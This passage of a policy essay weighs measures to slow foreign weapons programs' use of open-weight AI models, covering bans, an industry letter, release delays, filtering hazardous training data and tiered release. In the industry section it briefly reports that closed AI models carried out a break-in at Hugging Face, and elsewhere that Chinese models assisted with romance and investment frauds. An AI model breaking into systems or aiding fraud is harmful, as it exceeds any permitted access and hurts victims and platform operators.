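A ban on open releases is easiest to enforce before a model is published, because few companies can train one near the frontier and a government can order those in its territory not to release it. After release, the government would have to police hosting sites, private copies and users abroad. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether anyone could implement a ban on open-weight models at all. Khawam thinks export controls can still help if they apply at the right chokepoints, which is consistent with targeting developers rather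 than everyone who might hold a copy.

Even a rule for developers would have to settle the difficult question of which models were too capable to publish, and regulators would need to update the answer as AI improved. If they didn't, the rule would soon cover models that were no longer near the frontier, and its cost would rise without adding any useful lag.

If nobody could publish the best models, a few companies and the governments that regulate them would also decide who could use those models and for what. Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state media outlet, argues that open weights spread the ability to govern AI, because testing a model for dangers takes far less computing power than training one. The argument is convenient for Chinese state media, but it is correct. However, power remains concentrated even with open weights, because the few companies that can train these models can also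 stop publishing them.

### The industry dispute

On July 24, 2026, a group of companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter opposing restrictions on open-weight models. It began with 179 signatories, according to Just Security, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined later. Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia also signed.

The signatories concede that a developer can't control weights after releasing them. They argue that openness gives defenders models comparable to the attackers', lets many people look for flaws, and avoids dependence on a few providers whose closed models can also fail. The break-in at Hugging Face, which closed models carried out that same month, supports their point about closed models.

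The letter is less convincing about state weapons programs. Its main example is cybersecurity, where defenders can act much faster than they can against a biological weapon. The signatories ask for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but waiting for a demonstrated harm makes little sense when the first one could be a biological attack.

Many of them would also profit from open weights. Nvidia and AMD sell chips to companies that run their own models, while Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing power. Startups save money by not paying for closed models. It is less clear whether OpenAI and Google would profit, because they sell leading closed models but have also published open-weight ones. They may prefer competing with open models to having regulators decide what anyone may release.

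Anthropic did not sign. It opposes a "blanket ban on open-weights models", as Just Security quotes it, but wants policies to stop companies based in authoritarian states from distilling American models. Anthropic sells its best models only as a service, so it would gain customers if Chinese competitors fell behind. Uren reports that a source close to the Trump administration told Axios that leading AI laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months, but doesn't name the laboratories. A company's commercial interest is a good reason to check its evidence, but doesn't show that the evidence is wrong.

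Preventing distillation would slow developers down instead of stopping their releases, as a ban would. It could add meaningful lag if Chinese companies depend on the outputs of American models. But Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, doubts that distillation can explain Kimi K3's performance, even though OpenAI would have an interest in saying the opposite. The researcher Nathan Lambert also thinks people overstate distillation's importance. If they are right, stopping it would gain little time.

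Others want restrictions for reasons unrelated to weapons programs. A second article in Just Security says that Chinese models assisted with romance and investment frauds, while comparable American models nearly always refused. It also objects that Chinese models displace American open-source developers. Williams (2026) similarly warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Keeping Chinese models out of American offices might help with these problems, but it would not lengthen the lag for a foreign government.

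Uren thinks an outright American ban would make no sense, because Chinese open-weight models are cheap, private and good at security work. But he also expects frequent releases of highly capable open models to end, because neither the American nor the Chinese government will tolerate them for much longer.

### Short release delays

Developers already leave a short gap between launching a model as a service and publishing its weights. Moonshot uploaded Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launch, on July 27, and Z.ai waited about two weeks with GLM-5.3. A government could require such gaps or lengthen them.

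A two-week delay does legitimate users little harm, but it hardly slows a weapons program. In the example of the 24-month research stage, lengthening a four-month lag by two weeks delays the program by about nine days. Only defenders with software to patch can use the extra two weeks.

A delay is at least hard to get around while it lasts, unless a state steals the weights. It gives no protection after the two weeks end.

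Longer delays would add more lag. If every leading Chinese developer waited an extra three months, the lag would grow by the full three months, because the best American open-weight model was further behind than that. The research stage would finish almost two months later. But a single company that released early would cancel most of the gain. It would have a strong incentive to do so, because an open-weight model attracts users partly by being new, and a competitor may well publish a better one within three months.

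The delay would also be more useful if testers had access to the model during that time, because they could check whether it was dangerous while it could still be withdrawn. Without testing, the delay would only postpone the release.

### Removing hazardous training data

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data can keep a model weak in one field without making it weaker in others. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported that removing cyberattack material lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model.

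These figures allow a crude estimate of the added lag. Without the filtering, Moonshot's new model would have scored 57.5 points higher than the previous one, and the filtering removed 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth. If the previous model was Kimi K3, the two launches were 14 weeks apart, so the filtering added a little over two weeks of lag. Progress is not that steady, and points near the top of a test may be harder to gain, so the true figure could be several times larger. But the filtered model did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks.

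Hacking may be unusually hard to filter out because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. A developer that wants its model to find and fix bugs can hardly keep it from learning what a bug looks like. Knowledge of dangerous biology is probably easier to separate, since most users never need it.

The best-known experiment on filtering biological threats out of training data is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered text. These models knew much less about biological threats than unfiltered ones but did as well on unrelated tests. The filtering still held after further training on up to 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) of the missing material, more than ten times as much as existing safeguards had withstood. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

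Anthropic got a weaker but similar result the same year. It filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of training data, and the model's accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell by 33% relative to random guessing. Its performance on other subjects did not drop noticeably.

Neither result is certain to hold for a frontier model, which is hundreds of times larger than the models in *Deep Ignorance* and might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary science. O'Brien and colleagues also found that their models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it in the conversation. That limits the protection against states in particular, because a government program can draw the information from its specialists, library and records, while a novice who lacks it can't supply it.

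A well-funded state could also pay to train the missing knowledge back in. It would need data, computing power and people who could judge the result. This would take time and cancel some of the benefit of a free model. Still, filtering seems likely to work far better against small groups than against a government with its own biologists.

How long the added lag lasts again depends on other suppliers. If one developer filters its data and another publishes an equally good unfiltered model a month later, the filtering adds a month of lag. If every leading open-weight developer filtered, the lag for that one kind of knowledge could last much longer than any release delay, and most users would hardly notice. This makes filtering a better option than a ban, even allowing for the doubts about frontier models.

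A vaccine researcher, for example, would find the filtered model less helpful with the pathogens that matter most, and would need a closed model or a specialized tool for that work. Developers could offer approved laboratories an unfiltered version as a hosted service, but they would have to train two models or add the knowledge to the filtered one later.

### Tiered release

Under a tiered system, how widely a model is shared depends on how dangerous it is. Özcan and colleagues propose basing openness on "rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety" instead of ideology or commercial pressure. A developer might first offer a new model as a service, then give the weights to approved researchers, and publish them only if tests showed the risk was acceptable.

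For most models this would add no lag and little burden beyond the testing. A model that crossed a dangerous threshold might stay closed for months or indefinitely. Unlike a ban or a uniform delay, this approach would concentrate the added lag on dangerous models, where it could do the most good.

The thresholds are hard to set because dangerous ability in biology is hard to measure. Size is much easier to measure, which is presumably why China's draft uses computing power and parameter counts. A tiered system based on size would hold back many harmless models and might miss a dangerous small one.

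The middle tier is also hard to keep secure. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. Those researchers had no particular reason to guard the files, and a stricter system could do better. But a state intelligence service could still get the weights without any public leak, by recruiting an approved researcher or setting up a plausible laboratory of its own.

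| Measure | Lag it could add | Main cost | How it holds up against a well-funded state |
|---|---|---|---|
| American ban on open releases | None while Chinese models lead | Loss of American open-weight models | No effect |
| Joint U.S.–Chinese ban | About ten months, if others are a year behind | Loss of new models for everyone who needs the weights | Works until another supplier catches up, but not on countries with good models of their own |
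| Two-week release delay | Two weeks | Very small | Works, then ends completely |
| Three-month delay by all leading Chinese developers | Three months | Moderate, mainly for users who need the newest weights | Works unless one developer breaks ranks |
| Filtering dangerous biology from training data | Until somebody publishes an equally good unfiltered model | Less help for some legitimate biologists | Partial, since the state can supply its own data and experts |
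| Tiered release | Months or more, for the few models held back | Testing, and slower access to those models | Depends on keeping every approved copy secure |

The last three measures would work better together. Filtering makes a model more likely to pass its tests, and a three-month delay gives testers time to run at least a small trial with people. But all three depend mainly on Chinese companies, which would have to adopt them without losing the foreign users that open releases bring in.
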